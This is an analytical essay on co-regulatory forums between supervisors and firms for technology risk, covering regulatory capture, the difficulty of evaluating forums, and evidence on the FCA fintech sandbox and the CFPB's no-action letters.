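# What Co-Regulatory Forums Between Supervisors and Industry Have Achieved for Technology Risk

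## What is a co-regulatory forum, and how could we tell whether one worked?

A co-regulatory forum is an arrangement through which a public authority and the firms it oversees share the work of setting, testing or applying rules. It may be a standing committee of bankers and central bank staff, a scheme that lets a start-up test a product under official supervision, a channel for exchanging data on cyberattacks, or an exercise that simulates a payment system failure. The public authority is usually a supervisor, which monitors particular firms and can require them to change.

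Finance and cybersecurity have relied on such forums for years, and governments have begun to use them for artificial intelligence (AI). The argument for them is that firms understand a new technology sooner and better than officials do, so officials have to talk to firms to find its risks. The main objection, which could also be true of the same forum, is that talking requires little of a firm and that a seat on an official committee can make the firm look safer than it is.

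### Between state rules and self-regulation

Ofcom's *Initial assessments of when to adopt self- or co-regulation* (2016), a statement by the UK communications regulator, sets out a range of options from no regulation to full statutory intervention. Between them are self-regulation, which an industry administers without formal oversight, and then co-regulation, which involves some statutory control. British advertising has moved along that range. According to the UK government's *Self- and Co-Regulation*, the industry started its own system for non-broadcast advertising in 1962, and a co-regulatory scheme with Ofcom extended it to broadcasting in 2004. Ofcom kept its statutory functions and serves as the enforcement backstop, meaning it has a credible power to compel or punish if cooperation fails.

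Self-regulation alone works poorly for some problems. Ofcom's *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* points to markets where a firm's conduct mainly harms people who are not its customers, and markets where firms think short-term and have invested little in their reputations. In AI, verification is a further problem. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models while they run, uses "self-regulation" only for providers that set their own standards without an independent certifier. Three of the mechanisms it assesses cannot work without such a certifier, because an attestation means little unless a trusted outsider can vouch for it.

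*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known theory of the middle ground between state regulation and private self-regulation. It argues that the two always coexist and that the useful question is how to mix them. A regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate only when persuasion fails, following steps that the book draws as an enforcement pyramid. In its example, the regulator first tries to talk a firm into complying, then sends a warning letter, imposes civil penalties, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. The pyramid narrows towards the top because most cases should end near the bottom.

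The middle steps matter because a regulator whose only sanction is closing a firm down cannot credibly threaten to use it against a minor offence. Even when compliance is cheap, a firm that can haggle will put off its costs and may win concessions along the way, unless delay itself brings heavier penalties. Ayres and Braithwaite add a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base, followed by "enforced self-regulation", state rules with discretionary punishment, and state rules with automatic punishment. The prospect of moving up this pyramid gives an industry association a reason to discipline its members.

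Ayres and Braithwaite had thin evidence that this works. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies had found a cluster of "benign big guns", agencies such as the central bank that held enormous powers but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others. In a later summary, *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite cites newer studies as support for the theory, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence.

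Enforced self-regulation is the fullest theoretical version of co-regulation. Braithwaite proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) as a way to control corporate crime. Each company writes rules for its own circumstances. Public-interest groups comment on them, and the regulator approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. The company's own compliance staff then do most of the inspecting, while government inspectors check that those staff are independent and tough enough. A breach of the approved rules is a breach of the law. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the compliance director must report it to the regulator or face prosecution.

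That last duty addresses a weakness of voluntary schemes. Company insiders are often better than government inspectors at finding violations, because they know the laboratory or plant and can look around without raising an alarm, but they are not always more willing to act on what they find. Most technology-risk forums fall well short of this model because they include discussion and testing but not the step that turns a firm's promise into an enforceable rule.

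Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that cooperation also carries a risk. The Australian agencies were more likely to avoid prosecution when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning to the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Repeated contact lets both trust and favours grow, and the two look much alike from outside. An agency could limit favours by rotating its inspectors or narrowing their discretion, but that would also damage the cooperation.

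They propose tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a third party to regulation. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between regulator and firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In workplace safety the group might be a trade union. A consumer representative on an advisory committee, with no right to the underlying data and no power to go to court, therefore has only a fraction of the role they propose. The right to information would also be hard to grant in a forum on cyber vulnerabilities, where wide disclosure could help attackers. A more general objection concerns the assumption in *Tripartism* that the third party will push regulation towards the public interest. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their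 reforms are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite's partial reply is that rival groups should compete for the seat.

### Four kinds of forum

A consultative forum is a standing group in which supervisors and firms discuss risks and practice, usually without power to bind anyone. Supervisory staff meet senior risk and technology managers, sometimes with academics or consumer groups. Firms mostly describe how they use a technology, what worries them, and what they think of a draft. The supervisor keeps all its ordinary powers but does not exercise them at the meetings. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on how AI regulators acquire knowledge, von Knebel writes that such panels are quick and cheap to set up and can give early warning of new problems. Their advice may also be ignored, and their usefulness depends heavily on who sits on them. The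 European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI had four ethicists among its 52 members.

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a firm tests a product under a supervisor's watch, for a limited time and within agreed limits. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the approach in 2016. The participants are a single firm, the officials who handle its case and, often, real customers who carry some of the risk. The firm hands over its test plan and results, and the supervisor gives guidance and sometimes relaxes a requirement. The supervisor has considerable power, since it chooses who enters, sets the limits and can end the test. Von Knebel worries about cost and about preferential treatment for the firms that get in, and also that the authority as a whole may learn little if the lessons stay with a few case officers afterwards.

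In an information-sharing scheme, firms and government exchange data on threats, vulnerabilities or incidents, such as the network address behind an attack, a flaw in a widely used program, or an account of how an intruder got in. Often an industry body runs the exchange, and a government security agency takes part rather than the firms' own supervisor, partly because firms will hesitate to describe a breach to someone who can fine them for it. For the same reason, the scheme's rules may bar a supervisor from using shared material in enforcement. The supervisor then has almost no power within the scheme, though any separate legal duty to report incidents still applies.

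A threat-led test is a simulated attack on a firm's live systems. Specialists first use intelligence about real attackers to work out who would attack the firm and how. Testers then try those attacks while only a few of the firm's staff know about the test. A supervisor oversees the test, receives the findings and can press the firm to fix the weaknesses the testers exploited. Joint exercises are looser and involve many firms and authorities, which work through an imagined crisis together, perhaps around a table. Participants learn how they would coordinate rather than whether a particular system can be broken into.

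### Why each side takes part

Supervisors join these forums mostly to gain knowledge. Von Knebel notes that they struggle to match private-sector pay and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* argues that financial firms know more than their clients or regulators, so regulators cannot do their work without extensive contact with firm staff. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* (2023) describes the knowledge gap as wider in AI than in finance, where supervisors at least have data on past crises.

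A supervisor's manner also affects what people tell it. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on observation of nursing-home and coal-mine inspections, where inspectors who came as friendly persuaders learned more than those who came as tough enforcers. Safety managers would take the friendly inspectors aside and point out the problem that head office had refused to pay to fix. But the managers did this partly to avoid punishment themselves, and an agency that never punishes anyone gives them no such motive. If this carries over to technology forums, participants should speak most frankly where the tone is friendly and a credible sanction exists outside the forum.

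Firms take part for several reasons. A firm that knows how its supervisor will interpret a rule can design a product to comply with it. Firms can also influence a rule more easily while it is still a draft. Some forums offer legal protection, such as a temporary waiver in a sandbox or a promise that shared threat data will not lead to a penalty. A less creditable reason is to delay regulation. The supervisor may hold off from making a rule while a forum discusses the problem, so a firm that expects the rule to be expensive benefits from longer discussions.

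### Three forms of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator drifts towards serving the regulated industry's interests or adopting its view of the problem. People allege it freely, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Anyone who claims capture should state what the public interest was, specifically enough for others to dispute it, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and could plausibly have caused the shift. Showing that firms benefited is not enough. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where regulation still does some net good but less than it could. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and a forum could well suffer from it and still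 be worth keeping.

Material capture works through self-interest. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, lists the usual channels besides bribery: an agency depends on the industry for funds, legislators supported by the industry pressure the agency, and officials hope for a better-paid job with a firm they oversee.

Informational capture works through the information a regulator receives. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied American rulemaking, where agencies must consider everything that participants submit. Well-funded participants can bury an agency in technical detail until poorer groups give up and officials can no longer form their own view. Von Knebel adds that firms can also do the opposite and disclose only the information that suits them. Neither method has to involve corruption. *A Framework for the Private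 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulators who know much less than the firms find it hard not to defer to them.

Wagner goes further and argues that information capture can occur even when officials resist it, and even when nobody intends it. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would exclude the unintended case. I doubt the label matters much for judging a forum. It is more practical to ask whether the supervisor had any source of evidence besides the firms.

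Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, uses the term "cultural capture" for a subtler kind of influence, which works through shared assumptions rather than through money or argument. According to Kwak, officials tend to adopt the views of people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. Laboratory experiments support each tendency in general, including some in which participants favoured members of a group that the experimenters had formed at random. As Kwak fully concedes, it is harder to show that cultural capture decided a particular policy, because a person's beliefs always have several possible causes.

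*I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014), a survey of staff at the Dutch central bank and conduct regulator, is the closest thing to a direct measurement. Supervisors who had spent longer in the financial sector identified with it somewhat more, and those who identified with it more reported worse job performance. Both links were modest, with standardised coefficients of about 0.18 in absolute size. The second link disappeared among people who identified strongly with the supervisory profession, which hints that strengthening this professional identity could be a remedy. However, the performance measure was each respondent's guess at how their boss would rate them, and it correlated only weakly (0.17) with their formal annual evaluations. The survey supports the psychological mechanism but does not show that supervisors treated any bank more leniently.

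AI has most of the features that make regulatory capture likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and the concentration of resources in few hands. These features are a reason to suspect capture, but they don't show that it has happened in any particular forum. Whether a close relationship between regulators and industry serves the public is an empirical question (Reiss, 2012).

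### What would count as success

A forum's output is whatever it produces directly, such as meetings, reports and guidance. Changed practice is something a firm or supervisor does differently because of the forum. A safety outcome is a change in actual harm, such as fewer incidents, smaller losses or faster recovery. Each is harder to establish than the one before and does not necessarily follow from it. For example, a bank may rewrite its procedures after a forum's report and still have just as many failures.

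Two other questions apply at every level of this scale. Did the forum reveal a risk that the supervisor did not know about? And did it do anything beyond legitimation, which means making existing practice look approved or safe without changing it?

| Question | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Was there output? | Minutes, guidance, reports or completed tests exist | The forum lapsed and left nothing behind |
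| Did practice change? | A dated change in a firm's controls or a supervisor's methods, which records tie to the forum and which non-members did not make | Members' practice stayed the same, or non-members changed just as much |
| Did safety improve? | Less harm than in comparable firms or periods without the forum | Comparable firms did equally well, over enough incidents to tell |
| Did it reveal a hidden risk? | The risk is missing from the supervisor's earlier files and appears there after the forum | Every risk the forum listed was already in those files or in print |
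| Did it only legitimate? | Guidance describes what members already did, nobody changes anything, and firms or officials cite the forum as assurance | Some members had to change in order to meet the guidance |

The last row needs care, because guidance that writes down what the best firms already do may still change practice by forcing weaker firms to catch up. An evaluator who interviews only the leading firms will miss that change. Satisfied members don't show that a forum worked either, because firms could be pleased that it taught them something or that it left them alone.

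### Why proof is scarce

Firms usually choose whether to join a forum, and careful firms may be more likely to join. Suppose careful firms suffer one breach a year and careless firms two, and only the careful firms join an information-sharing scheme. Members will then have half as many breaches per firm as non-members, even if the scheme does nothing. A fair comparison would need members and non-members that were alike before the scheme began, or a scheme with more applicants than places that chose its members by lottery, which supervisors seldom do.

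The organisers also tend to write the evaluation, and both they and the members they survey have a stake in the result. Ayres and Braithwaite found that officials and executives put their best selves forward when they meet, so a cooperative mood in meetings is weak evidence of how a firm behaves outside them.

Confidentiality hides both successes and failures. If a test finds a way into a bank's payment system, the bank and its supervisor have good reason not to disclose it, so an outsider cannot tell whether the test found a weakness or found nothing. Published accounts therefore tend to focus on output, which outsiders can count.

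A forum's effect is also hard to judge because the events that matter most are rare. If serious incidents arrive independently at a steady yearly rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). For incidents that occur on average once in ten years, *r* is 0.1, so if a forum does nothing, the chance of five years without an incident is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If the forum halves the risk, *r* falls to 0.05 and the chance rises to e^(−0.25), or 78%.

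Five years without an incident are thus only about 1.3 times as likely if the forum halved the risk as if it did nothing. Someone who began with even odds between the two should end up 56% confident that the forum worked. An incident would not settle the matter either. The chance of at least one in five years is 39% if the forum did nothing and 22% if it halved the risk, so seeing one would lower that person's confidence from 50% to 36%. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 in the forum's favour would take about sixty years without an incident, and the chance of such a run would be only 5% even if the forum had halved the risk.

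A forum's effect would be easier to detect with more events. Fifty similar firms, each with a one-in-ten chance of an incident per year, should have about 25 incidents between them in five years if the forum does nothing and 12 or 13 if it halves the risk, a difference that is hard to miss. But this works only if incidents at different firms are independent. If a shared cloud provider fails and takes all fifty firms down, the evaluator has learned about only one event. Near misses are more common and could be counted instead of disasters, provided that whatever prevents the small failures also prevents the large ones. However, a forum that persuades firms to report more of their near misses can raise the reported count while the actual number falls.

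## What did fintech sandboxes change for firms, consumers and supervisors?

Laka, a British start-up, wanted to sell bicycle insurance without charging premiums in advance. Customers would pay at the end of each month, at a price based on the claims the group had made. Laka first tested this with real customers in the regulatory sandbox of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial services. By 2019 it was selling the insurance on a larger scale with no special restrictions.

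### One firm's path through the sandbox

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five criteria that applicants must meet. A firm must carry out or support financial business in the UK, and its idea must be genuinely innovative. The firm must also offer consumers an identifiable benefit, need a sandbox to test the idea, and be ready to start. The FCA opened the scheme in June 2016 and took firms in six-month cohorts. It accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two cohorts. Nine of the 50 never ran a test, some because they could not find a partner they needed.

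Each accepted firm works with a case officer. Laka needed to know which of its activities were regulated, and the FCA gave it an "informal steer". The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) describes a steer as only an initial view based on limited information. The firm relies on it at its own risk, and the FCA can still take enforcement action.

Laka then applied for restricted authorisation, a licence with legally binding limits, for example on the number or type of customers. The firm still has to meet the FCA's conditions for authorisation, but the FCA applies them in proportion to the size of the test. The FCA can also waive or modify some of its own rules, explain how it would interpret a rule in the firm's case, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action during the test (McKee and Troullinou, 2022, in *Innovation*). In the first year it used restricted authorisation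 most, so the typical start-up received a limited licence rather than an exemption.

Some requirements applied in full even to small tests. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance often could not meet the entry requirements for insurers, so they sold policies as intermediaries while an established insurer carried the risk. Firms that wanted to run trading platforms had similar trouble.

The FCA and Laka also agreed a test plan with safeguards for customers. Members' bills depended on other people's claims and could jump after a bad month, so Laka capped premiums. If claims came to £30 per member and the cap were £20, members would pay £20 and the underwriter would cover the rest. Among other firms, one promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case it had to make the loans. Most firms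 that offered automated financial advice had a qualified adviser check it. Many that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

Every firm also needed an exit plan for closing the test at any point with minimal harm to customers. After the test, each firm submitted a final report and then sought permission to continue, changed its model or stopped. Laka obtained full authorisation. About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort changed their business model significantly before launching more widely, and one used its exit plan because too few consumers signed up.

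### How far sandboxes have spread

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, 70% of them in emerging and developing economies. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* gives a more recent count of 199 regulatory sandboxes in 92 countries. The two counts may cover different industries, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to growth. Not all sandboxes are operating. The Datasphere Initiative's *Exploring the Sandbox Landscape in Asia* counted 54 across finance and other fields in October 2025, of which 33 were operating and 19 had only been announced.

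An open sandbox may still have few users. Taiwan approved ten cases in its sandbox's first seven years, and four of them went on to operate. An international network of regulators, led by the FCA, ran a pilot in 2019 for firms that wanted to test in several countries at once. According to McKee and Troullinou, 44 firms applied, eight were accepted and two reached the testing stage.

In the UK, demand has grown much faster than the number of places. The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, records 142 sandbox applications in 2025/26, up from 52 the year before. The FCA accepted 10% of them, or about 14 firms, compared with 34% in the first two cohorts. The usual reasons for refusal were that the firm did not need the support (59%) or that its idea was not genuinely innovative (58%), and many firms were refused for both.

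### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

The most influential evidence on sandboxes concerns funding. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024) that after entering the sandbox, UK firms raised 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any. Their earlier working paper, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), reports the same figures and explains the calculation in detail.

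The researchers used PitchBook, a commercial database, for records of funding deals between January 2014 and June 2019. By then the FCA had accepted 118 firms in five cohorts. PitchBook covered 106 of them, and 56 remained after the researchers removed large companies such as HSBC and firms with incomplete records. They added up the capital each firm raised in each quarter, which gave 908 observations. In about 94% of these, the firm raised nothing.

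Comparing these firms with fintech companies in general would mix the effect of the sandbox with the qualities for which the FCA chose them. The researchers therefore compared sandbox firms with one another. The cohorts entered at different times between November 2016 and April 2019, so firms in a late cohort could show what happened to funding before entry while firms in an early cohort were already inside. Suppose an early entrant's quarterly funding rises from £100,000 to £160,000, and over the same quarters a firm still waiting to enter goes from £100,000 to £140,000. The method would credit the sandbox with £20,000 and put the other £40,000 down to the market. In simplified form, the equation is:

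log(1 + *capital raised*) = *β* × *entered* + *firm effect* + *quarter effect* + *error*

The variable *entered* is 0 until a firm joins the sandbox and 1 from then on. The firm effect controls for anything constant about the firm, such as its location, and the quarter effect controls for anything that affects all firms at once, such as a boom in fintech investment. The remaining difference, *β*, was about 0.15, which the researchers read as a 15% increase. At the average deal size of $4.7 million, that is about $700,000. A few very large deals pull that average up, so the typical firm probably gained much less.

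Entering the sandbox also increased a firm's chance of raising capital in an average quarter by 3.1 percentage points, from 6.1% to 9.2%. For every eight firms in the sandbox, that is roughly one extra quarter with a successful funding round per year.

As a check, the researchers compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms that never entered, matched on age, industry, location, stage of business and the gender of the chief executive. The estimated increase was almost identical, at 15.1%. This check matters because the comparison between cohorts also measures later entrants against earlier ones, whose funding boost fades after about two years. If the earlier entrants' funding is falling back just as a new cohort enters, the comparison will overstate the new cohort's gain. Using firms that never entered avoids this problem.

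The 15% figure is less solid than the 50% figure because the researchers added 1 before taking the logarithm. This let them include quarters with no funding, but it makes the estimate depend on the unit of money. When a firm goes from nothing to $1 million, the logged value rises by 0.7 if the data are in millions of dollars and by 13.8 if they are in dollars. Cornelli and colleagues report that other statistical methods designed for data with many zeros also showed an increase, so the direction of the result does not depend on this choice, though the exact percentage might.

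They propose two explanations for the increase. The first is that investors know little about a young firm and take its acceptance by the FCA as a sign that it is worth a look. Consistent with this, the effect was larger for small and young firms, and entry brought in more first-time investors and a larger share of foreign ones, who would find it hardest to judge the firm for themselves. The second is that the case officer reduces the cost and uncertainty of dealing with regulation. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or financial regulation gained less, which is what one would expect if they had less need of the officer's advice.

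The researchers reject a third explanation, that entry is merely good publicity, because publicity should help all firms equally. This argument is weaker than the rest because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, a little-known firm has more to gain from publicity than a well-known one.

Funding rose in the first quarter after firms entered the sandbox, when most tests had produced few results. This timing suggests that investors were responding more to the FCA's choice of the firm than to anything the firm had learned from customers. Part of the funding effect therefore came from the legitimacy that acceptance gave firms before anyone had found out whether their products were safe.

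### Would the chosen firms have done well anyway?

The FCA selects firms for innovation and readiness, which investors also look for. Comparing one cohort with another removes permanent differences between chosen and rejected firms, but not differences in timing. A firm may apply when its product is nearly finished, which is also a natural time to raise money. Its funding would then rise around the entry date even if the sandbox had no effect. Cornelli and colleagues found no unusual rise in funding during the year before entry. This is evidence against a gradual build-up, but a firm could still become ready for the sandbox and for investors at the same time. Matching has a similar limit, because a database can record a firm's age and industry but not the quality of its idea.

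Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the first five cohorts of the same sandbox and reached a different conclusion. They distinguished a screening effect, where sandbox firms are better than similar outsiders throughout because the FCA chose well or strong firms applied, from a momentum effect, where firms improve after entry. They compared 38 sandbox firms with 38 others from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms were somewhat more likely to raise capital overall, but they did not become more likely to do so after entry. In a separate comparison of annual accounts from 46 pairs of firms, the sandbox firms had more staff than the others but did not grow significantly faster after entry.

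On this evidence, the FCA was good at attracting or picking promising firms, but it is doubtful whether the sandbox made them more promising. However, the sample is too small to overturn the earlier result from Cornelli and colleagues, who found an increase of 3.1 points. Hellmann and colleagues estimate a change after entry of about minus 1 percentage point per quarter, with a margin of error from roughly minus 8 to plus 6, a range that includes the earlier figure. They suggest that the results may also differ because the two studies treated firm characteristics such as age differently.

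A stronger test would compare applicants the FCA only just accepted with those it only just rejected, since the two groups should be nearly alike. The FCA would have to release its application scores, if it keeps any. Until someone makes that comparison, the funding figures are good evidence that sandbox firms attracted money but weaker evidence that the sandbox was the reason. The Global City, which promotes the UK industry, is less careful in *When regulation enables innovation*, where it quotes the 50% and 15% as reflecting "a structural advantage that the UK deliberately created".

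There is less evidence from other countries, and most of it comes from case studies and regulators' own accounts. The UK also had an unusually large fintech industry before its sandbox opened, so the UK result may not apply elsewhere. The World Bank warns that in countries with few fintech firms, a sandbox can take more of the regulator's staff time and attention than its benefits justify, and notes that some such sandboxes attracted hardly any applicants.

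### Speed and survival

The FCA found that it decided sandbox firms' applications about 40% faster than standard ones, at least among insurance intermediaries and payments firms. But the count starts when the firm submits its application and leaves out the weeks of help that came before, so a firm that spent two months preparing with a case officer may not have saved much time overall. The samples were also small, and the FCA adds that the two groups are not really comparable, because sandbox firms tend to have more complex models.

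Sandbox firms also seem to have survived more often. About two years later, 76% of the first cohort were still active in the UK, compared with 57% of rejected applicants. Rejected applicants are a better comparison than fintech firms in general because they also wanted to enter. But the FCA had judged them less innovative or less ready, so the 19-point gap reflects both the sandbox's help and the FCA's selection. Cornelli and colleagues also report a positive effect on survival, along with more patents, in the 2024 version of their paper.

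Many participants still failed. eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* cites a count by the news site AltFi, which found that 22% of the firms in the first six cohorts had gone out of business, including nine of the 24 in the second cohort. This is not necessarily bad news for a supervisor, because a sandbox has done its job if it helps a poor product to fail early, with few customers. A firm can also survive for years by selling something that harms people, so the effects on customers need to be measured separately from firms' survival and funding.

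### What happened to consumers and competition

The consumer benefits the FCA reports come from individual tests. In one, HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tried an app with automatic savings rules. Customers who used the rules saved about 30% more than in the same month a year earlier, and about 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. In another, a firm sent money from the UK to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer arrived within an hour and cost 5% to 50% less than the best alternative. Customers in those tests gained, but the FCA chose which examples to publish, and one month of higher savings is weak evidence that customers kept saving more over the following year.

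There is little evidence on whether sandboxes reduced harm to consumers. The 2017 report says that all tests adhered to the standard safeguards, which shows that firms did what the FCA asked but not whether customers lost money anyway. The 2019 evaluation set out three hypotheses, about regulatory certainty for firms, better products and competition, and a supportive environment for innovation. It did not include a hypothesis that customers of sandbox firms would suffer fewer losses or have less cause to complain. Cornelli and colleagues state that it was too early to evaluate the effect on consumers' welfare or on financial stability, and Hellmann and colleagues studied only business outcomes. None of these studies compared complaints, losses or compensation at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox.

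Researchers could in principle make such a comparison by following the customers of accepted and rejected applicants for several years after launch and counting upheld complaints per thousand. They would need to look beyond the test period, because that is when safeguards are strongest and customers fewest. A product that works for 500 people with an adviser checking every recommendation may fail when 500,000 people use it without that check.

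The World Bank found that most sandboxes have some provision for consumer protection, but that the measures and the regulator's capacity to check them vary widely. *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?*, published by CGAP, a research partnership on financial services for poor people, includes a 2019 survey of regulators. Of the 23 respondents with a sandbox, almost 70% had put consumer safeguards in place, and just over half granted temporary waivers from full licensing.

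The FCA acknowledges that it could not quantify its sandbox's effect on prices or prove that established firms responded to the firms it had helped. Its evidence on competition comes from case studies in which a bank launched a product similar to a sandbox firm's. Around half of the tests involved a partnership between a start-up and an established company. Such partnerships can bring a new product to more people but do not necessarily give the established company a rival. Regulators who spoke to the World Bank reported mixed results on competition.

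The most encouraging evidence on competition comes from Hellmann and colleagues, who counted how many start-ups that had never been in the sandbox entered each industry and how many raised capital. After a firm joined the sandbox, more of these start-ups entered its industry two to three quarters later, and more raised capital a year later. They may have learned from the sandbox what the regulator would accept. But a growing industry could also produce both more sandbox applicants and more start-ups, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. The increases in entry and fundraising also do not show whether customers paid less.

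### What supervisors learned

In the survey by CGAP and the World Bank, 92% of respondents said a main motive for setting up a sandbox was to deal with a growing fintech industry, and 80% mentioned learning about innovations. Half said they had changed regulation in relation to sandbox testing "and similar initiatives", in areas such as crowdfunding, cloud computing and digital identity checks.

The half that reported a change was only about 14 regulators, since 28 had replied to a survey sent to authorities in almost 50 countries. They were describing their own work, and those with something to show may have been more willing to answer. The question also covered other schemes, such as innovation hubs, where firms ask the regulator for advice. CGAP then looked for confirmation in public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found little sign that the sandboxes had led to formal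 rule changes. It adds that the sandboxes' influence may have been informal or slow to appear.

In 2019, Kenya's Capital Markets Authority admitted Pezesha, an online platform through which investors lend to small businesses, to its new sandbox. Kenya had no specific rules for this kind of crowdfunding at the time. Pezesha completed its test in 2020, and the authority allowed it to keep operating under a letter of no objection. In 2022, Kenya adopted regulations on investment-based crowdfunding, which created a licence for platforms. This sequence is consistent with the test having informed the regulations, but Kenya might have adopted similar ones without it, since many countries regulated crowdfunding in those years.

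The FCA's sandbox changed some of the regulator's own practice. Other FCA departments began giving firms informal steers, and the FCA turned some steers on automated advice into general guidance for firms that had never asked for one. Those steers came from a separate unit that advises firms on automated advice, so the sandbox was only partly responsible for the changes.

The clearest candidate for a hidden risk that the sandbox brought to light is the difficulty participants had in opening bank accounts, although officials had already published research on this barrier to new firms. The FCA saw banks refuse whole categories of firm, especially those using digital currencies or providing payments, and apply their own criteria inconsistently. Some tests could not go ahead as planned. Seeing this directly added detail to what officials already knew. They may have learned more from tests of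 digital-currency transfers, where the FCA observed that changes in the currency's value, delays in execution and a shortage of exchanges limited what firms could do.

It is also unclear whether supervisors needed a sandbox to learn these things. Some policymakers told the World Bank that rule changes came more from open conversation with innovators than from testing itself. Conversation also reaches many more firms. In the CGAP sample, the average innovation hub received 170 applications and the average sandbox received 13. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* counts almost 1,000 firms supported across all its innovation services, roughly a fifth of them through the sandbox. A live test is worth its higher cost when the open question is how customers will behave or whether a system will work, but a meeting may be enough when a firm only needs to know what a rule means.

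### Riskwashing, weaker protection and privilege

Critics object to sandboxes on several grounds. Brown and Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call it "riskwashing" when a sandbox makes a financial product appear less risky without making it so. Allen (2019), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, is concerned that regulators may weaken consumer protection to encourage innovation. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, argue that a sandbox gives chosen firms a privilege over their competitors, may confuse investors about which products are sound, and may tempt firms and regulators to trade favours.

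Supporters can answer the first charge by pointing to changes like Laka's cap on premiums, which reduced a real risk. But acceptance into the sandbox helps a firm's reputation whether or not its safeguards are any good. In a 2018 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, summarised by McKee and Troullinou, participants said that acceptance had raised their credibility with customers as well as investors. Customers may assume that the FCA has picked these firms as winners, although the FCA insists that it does not do this.

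Allen's worry is well founded when a regulator suspends licensing and lacks the staff to watch the test. But protection may be stronger than in the ordinary market if a firm needs a restricted licence and can serve only a few customers. Waiting also has a drawback because, as Ahern (2021) points out in *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers*, some risks become visible only once a product reaches the market. A small supervised launch may therefore reveal them with less harm than a large unsupervised one.

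Knight and Mitchell would keep sandboxes but reduce the privilege they give to admitted firms. They would admit every qualified firm, fix the terms in advance, keep tests short, publish detailed findings, and make clear that staying out is no reason for suspicion. They would also let industry groups manage entry for their members, which could widen access but would let the industry decide which firms to favour. Case officers are expensive, which limits how many firms a regulator can admit. The FCA now refuses nine applicants in ten, so publishing what each test found is probably the cheapest way to share the benefit.

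The United States has tried a related tool, the no-action letter, in which an agency states that it does not intend to take enforcement action against a firm over a particular practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first in 2017 to Upstart, an online lender whose model used applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. The letter covered the risk of the model breaching a law against discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart had to supply data and compare its model with a conventional one. In 2019 the CFPB published results from simulations that Upstart had run itself. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the conventional model, with average interest rates 16% lower, and showed no disparities that called for further fair-lending analysis.

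The next year the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes from Upstart for invented applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method, and a handful of invented applicants cannot establish how the model treated borrowers overall. But an outsider had raised a specific concern that was not apparent from the published figures. The case partly supports Allen. The CFPB obtained data it might not otherwise have had, but it gave up some of its threat of enforcement while depending on the firm's own analysis. In 2022 Upstart asked the CFPB to end the letter so that it could change its model without waiting for a review.

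The clearest case of riskwashing is Payactiv, a company that gives workers early access to their wages. The CFPB granted it a sandbox approval in 2020. Two years later, the agency told Payactiv that it was considering withdrawing the approval because the company's public statements had wrongly suggested an official endorsement. Payactiv then asked to end the arrangement so that it could change its fees. A supervisor can therefore correct misleading claims if it monitors what firms say about it and is willing to act. The CFPB closed both programmes in 2022, after concluding that they had not achieved their aims.

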